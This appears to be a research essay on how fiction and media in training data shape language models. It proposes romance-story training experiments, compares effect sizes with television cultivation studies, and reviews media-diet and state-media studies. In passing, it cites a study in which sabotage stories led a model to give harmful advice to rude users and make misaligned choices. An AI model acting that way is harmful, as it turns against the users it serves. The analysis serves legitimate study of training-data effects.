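Characters in romantic comedies often express doubts about love, but the endings are idealistic. Training a model on these stories could test what it learns when the lines and the ending disagree. A model that learns from how often each view appears should become more sceptical about love, while one that learns from how the story turns out should become more romantic.

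One reason to expect counts to matter more is that a model predicts each token only from the text before it. Suppose a friend warns the heroine in chapter three that marriage ruins everything, and she marries happily in chapter twenty. For a given state of the model, the friend's warning contributes the same change to the weights whether the marriage later succeeds or fails. A human reader who reaches the happy marriage can decide that the friend was wrong. The model learns about the marriage too, but mainly as something that follows the earlier scenes. Earlier research that Slocum and colleagues cite also suggests that when claims conflict, the one a model adopts often depends on how frequently each appears.

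To test this, researchers could write four sets of stories with the same characters and plots. Two sets would contain two doubts about love for every ideal, and the other two would reverse the ratio. In each pair, love would succeed in one set and fail in the other. Only two of the sets separate the explanations:

| Stories | If counts matter | If outcomes matter |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly doubts, but love succeeds | The model becomes more sceptical | The model becomes more romantic |
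| Mostly ideals, but love fails | The model becomes more romantic | The model becomes more sceptical |

After training, users could ask each model for advice in ordinary chats, such as whether to leave a good partner and wait for "the one". In the training stories, the same characters should voice both the doubts and the ideals. If a sensible friend voiced all the doubts, the Assistant might adopt them because it resembles that friend.

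A fifth set could open at the couple's tenth anniversary and then go back to tell the story, so that the model trains on the doubts after text showing that the marriage worked. If the ending influenced the model only in this version, the order of the text would matter as well as its content. Researchers could also test the effect of rewards by following the same declaration of love with a kiss in some stories and tears in others.

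### How models differ from audiences

A model doesn't choose its training text, so experiments on models avoid the self-selection that weakens surveys of romance viewers. Researchers lose this advantage when they compare finished products from different companies, because each company chooses both the training text and the later training.

Training text also reaches a model more reliably than a film reaches a viewer, who may not be paying attention. Nearly every token changes the model's weights at least slightly. This supports the claim that models learn relational scripts from fiction more than the claim that they follow those scripts.

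A model has no experience of marriage to correct what it has read about marriage, so text matters more for a model than for a human viewer. But fiction is only part of that text, which also includes advice columns and real couples' messages. Human viewers also bring existing wishes to a love story, such as not wanting to be alone, and the story may suggest ways to fulfil them. A model may have no such wish when it trains on the story, so findings about how people learn relational scripts are weak evidence about whether a model would acquire a relational goal.

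The most serious difference between models and human audiences is post-training, in which developers score thousands of a model's replies and adjust its character accordingly. Viewers go through nothing similar. Post-training can suppress a habit learned from fiction, leave it alone or strengthen it. Inferring how a chatbot says goodbye from the novels in its training data therefore requires evidence about how its developers trained it to handle goodbyes.

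### Why the effect sizes are hard to compare

The changes in models look much larger than those in people. For two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the effect size is

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

In *Story Imprinting*, 100 sabotage stories raised the rate of harmful advice to rude users from 0.9% to 16%, an effect size (Cohen's h) of about 0.63. The fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 9% is a decrease of about 0.86 on the same scale. The pooled effect in cultivation research on television viewers corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.22. At face value, the effects on models are three to four times as large as the effect on viewers.

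That comparison is misleading, partly because h gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. A rise from 45% to 60% is about as many percentage points as the rise from 0.9% to 16%, but its h is only 0.30. This weighting is sensible for comparing proportions, but it means that an increase in a rare habit can produce a large h even if most conversations stay the same.

The two measures also involve different kinds of variation. The d of 0.22 depends on how much people differ, while the 16% is how often a few copies of one model gave harmful advice, with 720 test conversations per copy. More conversations would make the percentage more precise, but they wouldn't show how much the effect varies across other models. Tice and colleagues' error bars have a similar limit, since they show variation across eight wordings of the prompt.

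How much a model's replies vary depends partly on the setting that controls how it chooses them. Suppose training raises a model's probability of pleading at a particular goodbye from 45% to 55%. If the model samples its replies at random, the effect size (Cohen's h) is about 0.2. If the developers make it always choose the more likely of two replies, the same change in probability takes it from never pleading to always pleading, and h is 3.14, the largest possible value.

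Giving people and models the same questionnaire would solve only part of the problem. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that models' predicted answers differed less between countries than people's answers did. If the standard deviation of a model's answers is half that of people's, the same shift on a questionnaire produces an effect size (d) twice as large.

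The amount of exposure differs too. The researchers wrote their stories or documents to show a specific behaviour clearly, and compared models trained on them with models that weren't. Cultivation studies compare heavy viewers with light viewers, and even the light viewers have seen plenty of television. The large values of h show that targeted text can change a model, but they don't show that ordinary fiction influences models more than it influences people.

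### Models trained on media diets

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, trained copies of BERT on coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. They tested whether each copy could predict how its outlet's audience would answer surveys taken about a week later.

They turned the survey questions into sentences with a missing word. One sentence stated that closing most businesses was [blank] to address the outbreak, and the possible answers included "necessary". They scored each answer by how much the news had changed its probability:

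score = P(answer after training on the news) / P(answer before)

The method also combined the probabilities of synonyms, such as "required". Across outlets and questions, the scores correlated at 0.46 with the share of people who chose each answer, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news. The predictions were better for groups who followed coronavirus news closely, as one would expect if the scores reflected what people had absorbed.

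But people also choose news that suits them, and outlets write for the audiences they have. An outlet's articles could therefore predict its readers' opinions without having changed them. The researchers adjusted for age, education, race and gender, but that can't rule out the possibility that readers' earlier political views explain the result. A study that trained a model on Hallmark scripts to predict whether Hallmark viewers believe in soul mates would have the same weakness.

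Later work has made models better substitutes for survey respondents. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models on real survey answers from different groups and reduced the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46%. *Debiasing International Attitudes* (2025) simulated Americans' changing views of China by giving AI agents a selection of each year's news and then surveying them. In all this research, the model stands in for an audience, and it could predict perfectly that romance fans believe in soul mates without ever expressing that belief to its own users.

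Research on state media comes closer to testing what models themselves adopt. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial chatbots described China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. That difference could have several causes, but the researchers also ran a more direct test by further pretraining models on Chinese state-coordinated media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that this made the models more favourable to the Chinese government.

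This is close to what cultivation theory would predict, with the model as the audience. Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, has since found that newer models can complete more phrases from state media than the models in the original study could. But remembering a phrase isn't the same as agreeing with it, and a more favourable answer about a government is very different from a change in how a model treats the person asking.
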